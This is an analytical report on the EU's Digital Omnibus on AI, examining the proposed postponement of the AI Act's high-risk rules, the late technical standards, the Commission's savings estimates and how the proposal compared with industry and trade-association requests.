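# The Digital Omnibus's proposed AI Act delays and how far they matched industry demands

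## The AI Act's original timetable and the late standards

The Digital Omnibus on AI is a European Union regulation that amends the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it on 19 November 2025, and it has been in force since 27 July 2026. Its best-known provisions postpone the AI Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, which must meet requirements on matters such as data, documentation and human oversight before companies may sell or use them in the EU. The Commission argued that the technical standards companies needed for compliance were late. Companies and trade associations had asked for a delay through much of 2025, though on differing terms.

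### High-risk systems and their dates

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties apply only from later dates. The ban on a few practices, such as social scoring, has applied since 2 February 2025. The duties for general-purpose AI models (models usable for many tasks, such as large language models) have applied since 2 August 2025. Most of the remaining rules were due to apply in August 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a note to national delegations.

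The Act has two kinds of high-risk system. An Annex III system is high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III to the Act. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, gives the example of CV-sorting software for recruitment. A listed system is exempt from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. An Annex I system is high-risk because it is a product covered by existing EU product law, or a safety component of one. AI in robot-assisted surgery is an example, since medical devices have their own EU law. The high-risk rules were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 and to Annex I systems from 2 August 2027. Cars, aircraft and trains are listed in a separate part of Annex I, and the requirements will apply to them only through later changes to the laws of those sectors.

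Most of the work falls on the provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market. A provider must manage the system's risks, check the quality of its data, write technical documentation and build in automatic logging. It must also give users adequate information, make human oversight possible, and reach suitable levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The company also needs a quality management system, and the product must undergo a conformity assessment. Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) estimate in *European AI Standards* that 10 to 20 per cent of EU AI companies have high-risk systems, though the estimates they drew on ranged from 5 per cent to a third.

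### What a harmonised standard gives a company

The legislators deliberately wrote these requirements in abstract terms. Article 9, for instance, allows a system onto the market only if someone has judged its remaining risk "acceptable". *Standard Setting* (Pouget, Holtman and Emborg, 2022) explains that a standard could specify to whom the risk must be acceptable, how to estimate it, which hazards a competent provider should already know about, and when to consult the people affected.

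A harmonised standard starts with a request from the Commission. The Commission sent its AI Act request to CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies whose members are the national standards institutes. Volunteer experts on their joint AI committee, JTC 21, write the drafts by consensus. The national institutes then vote and comment on each complete draft, a stage called enquiry. The committee revises the text, the institutes hold a formal vote, and CEN and CENELEC publish the result. The Commission then checks the standard against its request and the Act. If the standard passes, the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal, which can take several months after publication.

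Citation gives a standard its legal effect, the presumption of conformity. If a company follows the cited standard, authorities and courts presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards, this shifts the burden of proof to the authorities, who would have to show that the system does not conform. Existing international standards cannot readily be used instead. The best-known one for AI management, ISO/IEC 42001, has different aims and definitions from the Act's, so the Commission asked for a new standard.

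Companies are free to comply without the standards. A provider can interpret the Act itself, with the help of handbooks and legal opinions, and defend its reading if an authority asks, but this is expensive and risky. Kilian and colleagues warn of a "negative" presumption, in which authorities come to distrust any proof of compliance that is not based on the standards. Bitkom's *Status and challenges in the standardization of high-risk requirements* (2024), a position paper from the German digital industry's association, notes that AI products take a long time to develop, so a company that starts without a standard may have to rework its product at great expense once the standard appears. Most companies cannot see the drafts, because only committee participants have access to them.

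Bitkom has an interest in making this claim, but experience with earlier EU laws partly supports it. In a post on the standards delay, Smith gives the example of the cybersecurity duties under the Radio Equipment Directive. Until the Commission recognised a standard for those duties in 2025, nearly all manufacturers had to plan for an expensive outside assessment instead of a self-assessment.

If the standards bodies miss their deadline, the Act also allows the Commission, under certain conditions, to adopt "common specifications", official interim rules that serve in place of a standard. By July 2025, according to Pouget and colleagues, the Commission had given no public sign that it meant to use this power.

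### How late the standards were

The Commission requested the standards on 22 May 2023, before the Act was final, and set a deadline of 30 April 2025. That left about 23 months, which was tight even for an ordinary subject. The median time for a European standard after such a request is 28.5 months, according to a figure Kilian and colleagues cite, and JTC 21 had about 35 documents to prepare.

In August 2024 the committee's chair told the press to expect the standards at the end of 2025, and in September CEN and CENELEC formally reported "significant delays" to the Commission. The standards missed their April 2025 deadline. In May, the press reported on an internal timeline under which most of them would come shortly after 2 August 2026, when the Annex III rules would already apply. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025)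 nevertheless set a new deadline of 31 August 2025, ten weeks away. The committee's own work programme scheduled the vote on the central risk management standard for 30 September 2026, so nobody close to the work can have expected the new deadline to be met.

On 23 September 2025, a presentation to a working party of national governments gave a realistic date for the first standards, the third or fourth quarter of 2026 (Council of the EU, *Standards in support of AI Act*, 2025). It also gave the Commission's revised deadline as August 2026, a year later than the date in the decision. The presentation attributed the slow pace to the novelty of the subject, the time that consensus takes and the large number of experts who had never drafted a standard. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) adds two technical causes, the stochastic behaviour of AI systems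 and the dependence of that behaviour on their data.

In mid-October the boards of CEN and CENELEC took what they called exceptional measures to have the delayed standards ready by the fourth quarter of 2026. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A draft that did well at enquiry could skip the formal vote. MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is ‘exceptional,’ EU standard-setters say* (2025) reports that several of the key people involved opposed this departure from the usual consensus. Even on the accelerated schedule, providers of Annex III systems would have had to comply for months before any of these standards existed, and longer before the Commission could cite them. Providers of Annex I systems, with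 their extra year, might have had a few months to prepare.

Many governments were late as well. Each member state had to name its supervisory authorities by 2 August 2025. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, a study on the site AI-Regulation.com, found that 13 of the 27 had announced none by 23 July and that 21 had not yet submitted an implementing law. A dispute over which body would get which powers reportedly delayed France, and an early election delayed Germany. In June 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the Act, counted nine states that had named both required types of authority and six that had named neither.

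### How much time companies needed

The most specific evidence on preparation time comes from the study by Kilian and colleagues, published in March 2025. They interviewed 23 European organisations that build AI applications, including the French model developer Mistral and the defence company Helsing. The organisations ranged from start-ups to large corporations and public bodies, in sectors such as finance, health care and manufacturing. The study found that providers would effectively have about 6 months to prepare but needed at least 12. *Making digital regulation work*, a summary on the OECD's AI policy site, adds that a single standard takes 6 to 12 months to implement and that compliance would cost a small or medium-sized company around €200,000 a year or more. It calls for an extension of at least 12 months.

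The authors calculated the 6 months by counting from early 2026, when they expected the standards to be cited, to August. By the autumn that had become far too optimistic, and for Annex III systems the true figure was negative. The 12 months is based on interviews with companies, which have reason to ask for more time when they face a deadline. The authors are not neutral either. Kilian sits on the board of the German AI Association and runs an AI testing company, and Jäck works for a policy institute of the investor General Catalyst. The 23 organisations interviewed are also too few to represent the whole market, and one of them, Helsing, works in defence, which the Act mostly exempts. Still, Pouget and colleagues, who come from research and non-profit organisations, also treat a year between standard and obligation as the ideal, so a year looks like a fair estimate, at least for a company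 that wants to rely on the standards.

Kilian and colleagues had also written that if the standards slipped further, legislators could, as a last resort, postpone the high-risk rules, as they had postponed the EU's medical devices law by a year in 2020.

### From "no stop the clock" to a draft delay

Poland, which then chaired the Council of the EU, promoted a "stop-the-clock" at a meeting of ministers in Luxembourg on 6 June 2025. This would postpone the dates on which parts of the Act apply. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, did not rule it out, according to the Agence Europe headline *Henna Virkkunen does not rule out delay in implementation*. The Czech Republic wanted a delay of at least two years, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

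In early July a group of European chief executives published a letter asking for a two-year delay, and US companies were pressing for one too. On 4 July the Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told reporters that "there is no stop the clock", and ruled out both a grace period and a pause. He said the deadlines were set in a legal text (Foo, 2025, *Artificial intelligence rules to go ahead, no pause, EU Commission says*). That was correct, and the Commission cannot change a date in the Act by itself. But it can propose a law that does, and it was already planning a package to simplify the EU's digital rules. According to the IAPP, another spokesperson said all options remained open for that package.

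By the start of September the Commission was plainly considering a pause. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU decision on pausing parts of AI Act pushed back*, reported that the Commission had put off deciding whether to propose one, partly because so many national authorities were missing.

In a speech on 16 September, Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and president of the European Central Bank, called the AI Act a source of uncertainty and asked for a pause of the high-risk stage "until we better understand the drawbacks" (Draghi, 2025, *Mario Draghi in Brussels*). The speech carried weight in Brussels because the Commission had taken much of its agenda from his 2024 report on competitiveness. He granted that the first rules had caused no major complications. He did not mention the standards. He wanted regulators to judge AI after the fact, by its real capabilities and demonstrated risks,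 so a pause on those grounds would not end when the standards arrived.

Denmark, which had taken over the chair of the Council from Poland in July, prepared a discussion note for the working party's meeting on 23 September, which also included the presentation on standards. Denmark used the note to ask governments whether the late standards could justify a "pause", according to Agence Europe's *EU27 remain divided over potential postponement of implementation of AI Act*. The note was created on 12 September, according to its register entry, the Austrian Parliament's *Discussion note on implementation of the Artificial Intelligence (AI) Act* (2025).

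EU governments disagreed about pausing the AI Act. On 29 September, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries divided over potential AI Act pause* that more governments favoured a delay than opposed one. The supporters included Denmark, the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Portugal. Spain, Austria, the Netherlands and Latvia were opposed, and Germany, France and Italy would not commit themselves. A government's own readiness does not explain its position. Austria and the Netherlands opposed a pause although neither had announced its authorities by late July, while four of the five supporters named here had at least published their plans.

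On 10 October, Denmark's digital minister, Caroline Stage Olsen, argued for a pause. Companies could not comply without guidelines and standards, the minister said, adding, "It's our fault if we're not ready". Stieffatre's *Danish Presidency of Council of EU still pushing for regulatory pause* also reports a warning from the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights group, about a vicious circle in which talk of a pause gives member states a reason to put off naming their authorities. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, had already said in the summer that a delay was acceptable but that a long one would make the law lose momentum.

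At the time of that October report, the Commission still showed little inclination to reopen the Act. Four weeks later, the Financial Times reported on a draft that would reopen it. According to its story, carried by The Irish Times as *EU set to water down landmark AI Act* (2025), the Commission was considering a one-year grace period for companies that broke the high-risk rules. Providers of generative AI systems already on the market would also get a year to adapt, and fines under the new transparency rules would wait until August 2027. A senior EU official told the Financial Times that the EU had been "engaging" with the Trump administration over changes to the Act. A spokesperson said that the Commission was still considering options and remained "fully behind the AI Act and its objectives".

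The late standards alone do not explain this change of position, because the press had reported in May, seven weeks before Regnier's refusal, that most of them would miss August 2026. In the months after the refusal, the standards bodies themselves confirmed the dates, about half the member states missed a deadline, more governments came to favour a delay, and companies and Washington kept up their pressure.

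## What the Commission proposed on 19 November 2025 and why

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), published on 19 November, proposed postponing the AI Act's high-risk rules by up to 16 months. The draft reported earlier that month would instead have given companies that broke those rules a grace period. The published text also cut the extra time for existing generative systems from a year to six months. It contains 33 amendments to the AI Act, an explanatory memorandum, and recitals (the numbered paragraphs in which EU legislators state their reasons).

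### How the start dates would move

Under the proposal, the high-risk rules would start to apply after the Commission adopted a decision confirming that adequate support measures were available. They would apply 6 months after the decision to Annex III systems and 12 months after it to Annex I systems. Even if the Commission adopted no decision, the rules would apply no later than 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 to Annex I systems. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, so the longest possible delay was 16 months for Annex III systems and 12 months for Annex I systems.

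| Date of the Commission's decision | Annex III rules apply from | Annex I rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February 2027 | 1 August 2027 | 1 February 2028 |
| 1 July 2027 | 2 December 2027 (backstop) | 1 July 2028 |
| 1 September 2027, or no decision | 2 December 2027 (backstop) | 2 August 2028 (backstop) |

A decision made after 2 June 2027 could not affect Annex III systems, because the six months would end after their backstop date. For Annex I systems, the cutoff was 2 August 2027.

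The Commission did not define "adequate". Recital 22 says the support measures "may include harmonised standards, common specifications, and Commission guidelines", which leaves unclear whether guidelines alone would be enough. The Commission writes those guidelines itself, and it was already preparing one set on the high-risk requirements and another on the obligations of providers and deployers (the organisations that use AI systems). It could therefore have started the countdown before any standard existed, although following guidelines, unlike following a cited standard, would not give a company a presumption of conformity.

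If the Commission had waited for the standards, its decision would have made little difference. The standards were expected at the end of 2026 and their citation some months later, so a decision in spring 2027 would have brought the Annex III date forward only from December to the autumn. The Commission also gave delays in naming national authorities as a reason for the postponement, but its decision did not depend on them, so the obligations could have started to apply in a country that had still not named an authority.

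2 August 2026 remained the legal date until the European Parliament and the Council adopted the amendment, so companies had to keep preparing for it even though the Commission no longer considered it justified. The Commission wanted the regulation to enter into force three days after publication, "as a matter of urgency". CADE's *EU’s Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules*, an article from a civil society project, pointed out that if negotiations ran past August, authorities could technically enforce rules that the legislators might then postpone retroactively.

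### Systems already on the market

Under Article 111 of the Act, the high-risk rules do not cover a system that was on the market before a cut-off date, unless its design changes significantly afterwards. The Act had set the cut-off at 2 August 2026. The proposal changed it to whatever day the high-risk rules began to apply.

Under Recital 21, a provider that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a product before the cut-off may keep selling units of the same type and model, with no new duties or certification, as long as the design stays the same.

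A later start date therefore exempts more systems, possibly for good. On the original timetable, the provider of a program that ranks job applicants and first goes on sale in October 2027 would have had to meet all the requirements before selling it. If the rules started on 2 December 2027, the program would be exempt, and the provider could still be selling it unchanged to private employers in 2035. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final compliance date, 2 August 2030. For Annex I systems, the cut-off for the exemption could move by two years, from August 2026 to August 2028, although their rules would start at most one year late. How long a system stays exempt depends on how often its provider redesigns it. Software rebuilt every few months would soon lose the exemption, while a stable credit-scoring model could keep it for years.

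The Commission presented this change as a clarification that would also give providers enough time. The EU's data protection authorities had opposed exempting existing systems in 2021, when the Act was still a proposal. They recalled this in a joint opinion of 20 January 2026, according to *EDPB EDPS issue joint opinion on the EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, a summary by the law firm Reed Smith. The opinion came from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions.

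The Commission proposed a separate and much shorter extension for generative systems. Article 50(2) of the Act was to require providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable way from 2 August 2026. Businesses had complained about the cost and difficulty of adding such marks to finished products. Under the proposal, systems on the market before that date would get six more months, until 2 February 2027. Newer systems would have to comply from the start.

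### The permanent changes

Several other amendments were permanent and unrelated to the late standards. The largest in money terms concerned AI literacy. Since February 2025 the Act had required every provider and deployer to ensure that its staff understood AI well enough for their work. The proposal replaced this with a duty on the Commission and the member states to "encourage" AI literacy training. Deployers of high-risk systems would still have to assign human oversight to trained people. The Commission argued that a uniform duty was ineffective and burdened small companies, but its evidence of ineffectiveness was stakeholder feedback on a rule less than ten months old. The EDPS (2026) and the EDPB recommended keeping the duty on companies and having any new duty on public authorities supplement it.

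The proposal also removed the Act's requirement that providers register an Annex III system in an EU database if they judge it not to be high-risk. They would only have to document that assessment and show it to authorities on request. The Commission called registration a disproportionate burden for systems without significant risk. Its staff, however, estimated that registering would take two and a half hours, or €100, per company and affect at most 1,485 companies. The data protection authorities wanted to keep registration for public accountability, according to Mondaq's *EDPB EDPS issue joint opinion on simplifying AI rule implementation*. Their argument is stronger, since registration costs each company little and provides a record of which providers have exempted themselves.

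Another amendment covered sensitive personal data, such as data on health or ethnic origin. The Act let providers of high-risk systems process such data, exceptionally, to detect and correct bias. The proposal extended this to providers and deployers of all AI systems and models, and relaxed the test from "strictly necessary" to "necessary". The Commission reasoned that other systems can discriminate too, but it kept several safeguards. For instance, companies may use sensitive data only if synthetic or anonymised data will not do, and must delete it once they have corrected the bias. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the data protection authorities wanted to keep the stricter test and allow the processing only where the risk from bias is sufficiently serious.

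Small mid-caps would gain privileges that the Act had reserved for small and medium-sized companies, including simpler technical documentation and a lower ceiling on fines. Commission staff estimated that 1,250 small mid-caps would benefit, but their listed assumptions give only about 520. They assumed that there are 38,000 such companies, that 41 per cent of them use AI, that a third of those users develop it and that the Act affects a tenth of those developers.

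Finally, the proposal would move some supervision from the member states to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that already oversees general-purpose AI models. The office would become the sole supervisor of systems, such as ChatGPT, whose provider also developed the underlying model, and of AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities would continue to supervise AI in Annex I products. Commission staff expected the office to need 53 more posts, and separate national supervision to need at least 117.

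### Competitiveness and the savings estimate

The Commission said it proposed the package to make European companies more competitive by cutting their administrative costs, and because neither the standards nor the national authorities were ready. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus* (2025), a set of slides for national governments, puts competitiveness first and describes simplification as "a support tool to EU competitiveness". Competitiveness is a reason for permanently lighter rules, whereas unreadiness justifies a delay that ends when the support measures arrive, which is how the availability decision was meant to work. The Commission did not cite pressure from companies, but Slaughter and May's *AI Act changes*, a law firm's summary of the proposal, notes "intense lobbying" for the delay.

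The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), published with the proposal, contains the evidence for both reasons. It estimates that the AI Act amendments would save €297.2 to €433.2 million a year. The delay accounts for €68 to €204 million of this, or 23 to 47 per cent. Ending the literacy duty accounts for €222.75 million, more than half of even the higher total. That figure assumes that 222,750 companies would each save €1,000, an amount that staff offered as an upper limit and did not base on data about actual training costs.

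To estimate the savings from the delay, staff started from the Commission's 2021 estimate that the high-risk rules would cost all providers together €100 to €500 million a year, plus about €100 million for verification. They then assumed that complying without standards would cost 34 per cent more. They took this figure from a survey of companies that had signed the AI Pact, a pledge to follow parts of the Act early. A fifth of the respondents expected costs to rise by more than 80 per cent, 13 per cent expected a rise of 50 to 80 per cent, and 27 per cent expected a rise of 20 to 50 per cent. The other 40 per cent gave no figure. Using 80 per cent for the top group and the midpoints for the other two gives an average of 34 per cent only if those who gave no figure are counted as zero. Without them, the average is about 57 per cent. The survey had 44 respondents, who could skip sections,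 and the exact percentages fit only 15 or 30 answers to this question. The estimate may therefore just as easily be too low as too high.

Its timing is also odd. Staff listed the saving as recurring every year, although the delay could last at most 16 months. They assumed that the measures would start to apply in early 2027, months after the date the delay was meant to replace.

All this gives the competitiveness argument little support. Even the higher total equals about 0.05 per cent of the €791 billion in value that the EU's information and communication sector added in 2022. The competitiveness check annexed to the document contains no estimate of the effect on investment or AI use. Legal uncertainty may well cost companies more than paperwork does, but the Commission did not measure that cost.

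### Unreadiness, the consultations and the missing impact assessment

The argument from unreadiness has much better support. The standards bodies and many governments had missed their deadlines, and in a spring consultation on AI strategy, 62 companies that develop AI (77.5 per cent of that group) named missing standards, guidance or other tools as the main obstacle to applying the Act. In the Commission's panel for small companies, however, 30 per cent named uncertainty about the Act's scope and rules as their greatest difficulty, and 18 per cent named access to standards, guidance or tools. Guidelines can settle questions of scope, but postponing the rules only gives the Commission more time to write those guidelines. Recital 22 lists late guidance, which the Commission was responsible for producing, among the reasons for the delay.

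The European Commission cited 718 responses to three consultations in the spring, 513 to a call for evidence in the autumn and 106 from small companies. These totals cover the whole digital package, which also dealt with cookies, data sharing and cybersecurity. Only one of the spring consultations was about AI, and its questionnaire received 230 responses. The autumn call closed on 14 October, five weeks before the proposal. Companies and business associations sent 63 per cent of the replies to that call, and non-governmental organisations sent 9 per cent.

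According to the memorandum, feedback "converged" on the need for simpler application of some digital rules, but respondents disagreed about the delay. The European Commission's staff called the high-risk rules the most debated AI topic in the call for evidence. A broad majority of businesses wanted a new timetable, while almost all the non-governmental organisations that replied opposed one.

The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment, the study in which it normally compares policy options before proposing a law. It described the amendments as "technical in nature" and saw no options that it could meaningfully test and compare. That is hard to accept for the delay, because businesses had suggested several mechanisms in the call for evidence, from a pause in penalties to separate dates for each sector. The Commission could also have compared a delay with common specifications,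 or a movable date with a fixed one. It did not cite lack of time, although August 2026 was less than nine months away. Instead of an impact assessment, it offered legislators the staff document as a reference. In that document, Commission staff conceded that no reliable calculation of the Act's compliance costs existed, because most of the rules did not yet apply.

### Objections to the delay

The Commission's documents are inconsistent about what the delay would mean for fundamental rights. In the memorandum, the Commission expected no change because the amendments did not alter the requirements or the range of regulated systems. Its staff acknowledged that a later start could delay the benefits for people's rights, but judged this "proportionate" because applying the rules on time might be practically impossible or "extremely costly" and would restrict the freedom to conduct a business.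 Their figures hardly support "extremely costly" as a general description, since they assumed an average cost increase of 34 per cent, though some companies expected far more. When judging proportionality, the staff also did not consider that the enlarged exemption for existing systems could mean some people never get the protection.

Pingen (2026) reports in *EDPB and EDPS Warn Against Weakening AI Act Safeguards* that the two data protection authorities supported the aim of easing the Act's application but insisted that simplification must not weaken fundamental rights. According to a summary on dataprotection.ro, the Romanian authority's site, they accepted some of the reasons for the delay as "at least partially objective". But they were worried about how fast AI was changing, and they asked the legislators to consider keeping the original timetable for certain obligations.

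Consumer associations and other non-governmental organisations, joined by some standards bodies and citizens, had raised a different objection in the call for evidence, before the proposal appeared. They warned that slowing down implementation would discourage companies that were about to invest in compliance. The Commission's staff recorded this warning but answered it only indirectly, by arguing that the rules were not workable on time. A company that had prepared early would gain nothing from that work for up to 16 months, while a competitor could use those months to bring an exempt system to market.

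Others objected to the movable date, including some commentators who did not oppose a delay itself. SCL's *European Commission issues much anticipated Digital Omnibus* (2025), a report from a British association for technology law, warned that the uncertain timing could make the rules more complex. CADE called the date a "moving target" because the Commission could start the countdown whenever it found the available tools sufficient. According to Reed Smith, the data protection authorities also doubted that a movable deadline would give companies legal certainty.

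The Commission designed the mechanism to limit the uncertainty with backstop dates and to give companies 6 or 12 months to adapt after a decision. The 12 months for Annex I systems match the time that Kilian and colleagues found companies need to prepare. Providers of Annex III systems would get six months. They could start work as soon as the standards were published, without waiting for the decision, but if the Commission relied on guidelines alone, they would have no standard to follow during those six months.

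## How the proposal compared with what companies had requested

Before 19 November 2025, some companies and trade associations had asked the Commission to postpone the AI Act's dates by a fixed period. Others wanted the rules to wait for the standards, and a few wanted to pause the whole Act indefinitely. The Commission tied the delay to support measures, much as two large trade associations had requested. But it added backstop dates that no company had asked for, and it left general-purpose AI models out of the delay.

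### Requests for a fixed delay

The best-known request was the chief executives' letter of 3 July 2025. The EU AI Champions Initiative, a business group led by the investor General Catalyst, organised it, and the signatories included the heads of Airbus, ASML, Mercedes-Benz and Mistral. They asked for a two-year "clock-stop" covering both high-risk systems and general-purpose AI models. The duties for general-purpose models were due to start within a month, and the code of practice explaining them had not yet appeared. The executives argued that guidance was late, but they also wanted the two years for "further simplification of the new rules".

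News reports give different numbers of signatories. The Financial Times counted the heads of 44 companies, according to SiliconANGLE's *Europe's biggest companies call for two-year pause on EU's landmark AI Act* (2025). An AFP story on SpaceDaily counted 46 executives, and heise online's *Almost 50 European company bosses call for pause in AI Act implementation* gives a combined total of 46 companies, forums and associations. Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door* gives "nearly 50". The best figure for the day of publication is 46, and the Financial Times may have left out some of the associations. The initiative's website later listed 58 names, so others probably signed afterwards.

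In the autumn, Bitkom's *Position Paper on the Call for Evidence on the Digital Omnibus* asked for at least 24 more months for both Annex I and Annex III systems, with an equal delay for fines. The association cited the late standards and said companies often need more than 12 months to implement even one standard. Start-ups and smaller companies made a similar request on 14 October, when the European AI Forum's *Digital Omnibus (Digital Package on Simplification)* (2025) proposed a delay of at least 12 to 24 months.

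Bitkom took its figure on implementation time from the study by Kilian and colleagues. Kilian had signed the chief executives' letter, and his co-author Jäck worked for General Catalyst's policy institute, so the study is best read as informed advocacy.

### Requests tied to standards, and open-ended pauses

The most precise request came from DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association whose members include the largest American technology companies. In its *Digital simplification package* (2025), dated 4 June, it asked for each high-risk requirement to apply automatically 12 months after publication of the relevant harmonised standard, so different requirements could start on different days. Because the 12 months would run from publication, companies might have spent part of that time waiting for the Commission to cite the standard.

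CCIA Europe, which represents large technology companies, called for a pause in June, saying that critical parts of the Act were still missing (CCIA Europe, 2025). In October, it asked the Commission in *Simplifying the EU digital rulebook for innovation* (2025) to delay the Act until at least 12 months after "relevant guidance, codes of practice, or technical standards" became available. Read literally, the "or" would let the 12 months begin once guidance alone was available.

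Smaller companies made a conditional request too. In the European DIGITAL SME Alliance's joint letter, *Help Europe Lead in AI*, they asked the Commission not to enforce the high-risk rules before August 2027 or sooner than six months after all relevant standards, guidance and regulatory sandboxes (supervised test environments for new systems) were fully operational. The letter is undated but very probably came before the proposal, because it treats August 2026 as the date still in force and does not mention the Omnibus. The alliance's secretary general made the same case around October 2025 (Toffaletti, in *Why delaying AI Act enforcement is essential for European SMEs*). The alliance also published a report on the late standards that autumn, covered in MLex's *AI Act's enforcement is behind schedule, European Digital SME Alliance says*, which is probably the analysis the letter refers to.

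Two other requests had no end date. On 30 June, about 30 start-up founders and investors, including a co-founder of the Swedish company Lovable, called for a pause in a letter printed in Sifted's *Startups and VCs call on EU to pause AI Act rollout* (2025). They wanted the pause to last until the law was clear, according to MLex's *European CEOs call to pause EU AI Act* (2025). Meta's *Call for Evidence* (2025), submitted on 14 October, went furthest, asking for a pause in implementation and enforcement so that legislators could remove the rules for general-purpose models and rewrite the high-risk rules.

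| Who asked | Form of delay | Trigger | Wait after trigger | Latest date | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executives | Fixed, two years | None | None | August 2028 (Annex III), August 2029 (Annex I) | High-risk systems and general-purpose models |
| Bitkom | Fixed, at least 24 months | None | None | None; August 2028 and August 2029 at the earliest | High-risk systems, including fines |
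| European AI Forum | Fixed, at least 12 to 24 months | None | None | None | High-risk systems, including fines |
| DIGITALEUROPE | Conditional | Publication of each standard | 12 months | None | High-risk systems |
| CCIA Europe | Conditional | Guidance, codes or standards | At least 12 months | None | The AI Act |
| European DIGITAL SME Alliance | Conditional, with an earliest date | All standards, guidance and sandboxes | 6 months | None; August 2027 at the earliest | High-risk systems |
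| Start-up founders and investors | Open-ended pause | Legal clarity | None | None | The AI Act |
| Meta | Open-ended pause | Reform of the Act | None | None | The AI Act |
| Commission's proposal | Conditional, with backstops | Commission decision on support measures | 6 months (Annex III), 12 months (Annex I) | 2 December 2027, 2 August 2028 | High-risk systems |

### How close the delay came

The proposal matched the companies' requests most clearly in making the delay conditional. The Commission's trigger was closer to that of CCIA Europe, which had also counted guidance, than to that of DIGITALEUROPE, which wanted only harmonised standards to count. Both associations had asked for a 12-month wait, which the Commission proposed for Annex I systems, but it proposed only six months for Annex III systems. The small companies' letter also asked for six months, but with the stricter condition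 that every tool had to be working first.

None of the conditional requests included a backstop. Under those requests, the high-risk rules would not have applied until the standards were ready, however long that took. With a backstop, if the standards are very late, companies could have to comply with the rules without them.

The table shows when the high-risk rules would start under each plan if all the standards and other support measures became available on 1 January 2027 and the Commission confirmed this the same day. It also shows what would happen if both came a year later.

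| Plan | System | Measures ready 1 January 2027 | Measures ready 1 January 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission's proposal | Annex III | 1 July 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
| | Annex I | 1 January 2028 | 2 August 2028 |
| 12 months after standards | Annex III | 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2029 |
| | Annex I | 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2029 |
| Two-year clock-stop | Annex III | 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028 |
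| | Annex I | 2 August 2029 | 2 August 2029 |

If the measures are ready in January 2027, providers of Annex III systems get six months less to prepare than under the 12-month rule and 13 months less than under the clock-stop. If they are ready in January 2028, the Annex III rules start a month before the Commission confirms that the measures are ready, and 13 months earlier than under the 12-month rule. The later the standards are ready, the further the proposal is from the associations' requests. The standards bodies were aiming for the end of 2026, so the first case was more likely.

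When the proposal came out, CCIA Europe (2025) welcomed "more realistic timelines" but warned that companies might have only six to 12 months to comply if the Commission found the technical specifications ready early.

### Registration, bias data and other changes

Some of the permanent amendments match the requests more closely than the delay does. The Commission proposed ending registration for Annex III systems that their providers judge not to be high-risk. The European AI Forum had asked for this duty, in Article 49(2), to be deleted. DOT Europe, an association of internet companies, had made the same request, according to *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026), an analysis by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor corporate lobbying.

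DIGITALEUROPE had gone further and wanted to abolish the whole database, including the entries for high-risk systems, because it feared hostile actors would search it for sensitive uses. The Commission kept the database but proposed, as DIGITALEUROPE had suggested, that providers of exempt systems document their assessment and show it to an authority on request.

The Commission's amendment on sensitive data combines two sets of requests. Bitkom and the European AI Forum wanted to replace the "strictly necessary" test with "necessary", the usual wording of EU data protection law. Google wanted to extend the permission to use such data for detecting and correcting bias from high-risk systems to all AI systems and general-purpose models (Google's submission, *Call for evidence Digital Omnibus* (2025)). The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), an American trade association, asked for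 a similar extension covering the training of all systems and models. The Commission accepted the looser test and the wider scope, though only for bias, and did not accept Bitkom's argument that companies need to keep such data for as long as a system is in use.

Smaller companies also got most of what they wanted on AI literacy. The European AI Forum had asked the Commission to remove or clarify the duty to train staff, and the Commission proposed removing it for all companies.

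Bitkom had complained that the exemption for existing systems in Article 111 seemed to cover only individual units, identified by serial number, so a manufacturer might have to certify further units of an old model. Recital 21 of the proposal settles this in the manufacturers' favour. Bitkom had wanted the exemption to go further and waive the development-related requirements for any system whose development began before 1 August 2024.

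The extra time for marking synthetic content partly matched Google's request. Google wanted the transparency duties to start at least six months after the final code of practice on them, which was due about a month before August 2026. That would have meant early 2027 for everyone. The Commission proposed 2 February 2027, but only for the marking duty and only for generative systems already on the market.

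### Requests the Commission refused

The Commission's largest refusals concerned general-purpose AI models. The chief executives had wanted it to suspend the duties that apply to these models, and Meta had wanted it to remove them, but the Commission proposed neither. It also kept the Act's compute threshold, under which a model is presumed to pose a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Google had asked for 10^26, ten times as many, arguing that the lower figure would soon cover models that were no longer among the most advanced.

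Google, Meta and CCIA Europe had objected to how the Act appears to extend EU copyright rules to training outside the EU. CCIA Europe wanted the relevant parts of Recital 106 deleted. The Commission left them in, and when the proposal appeared, CCIA Europe called both this and the threshold missed opportunities.

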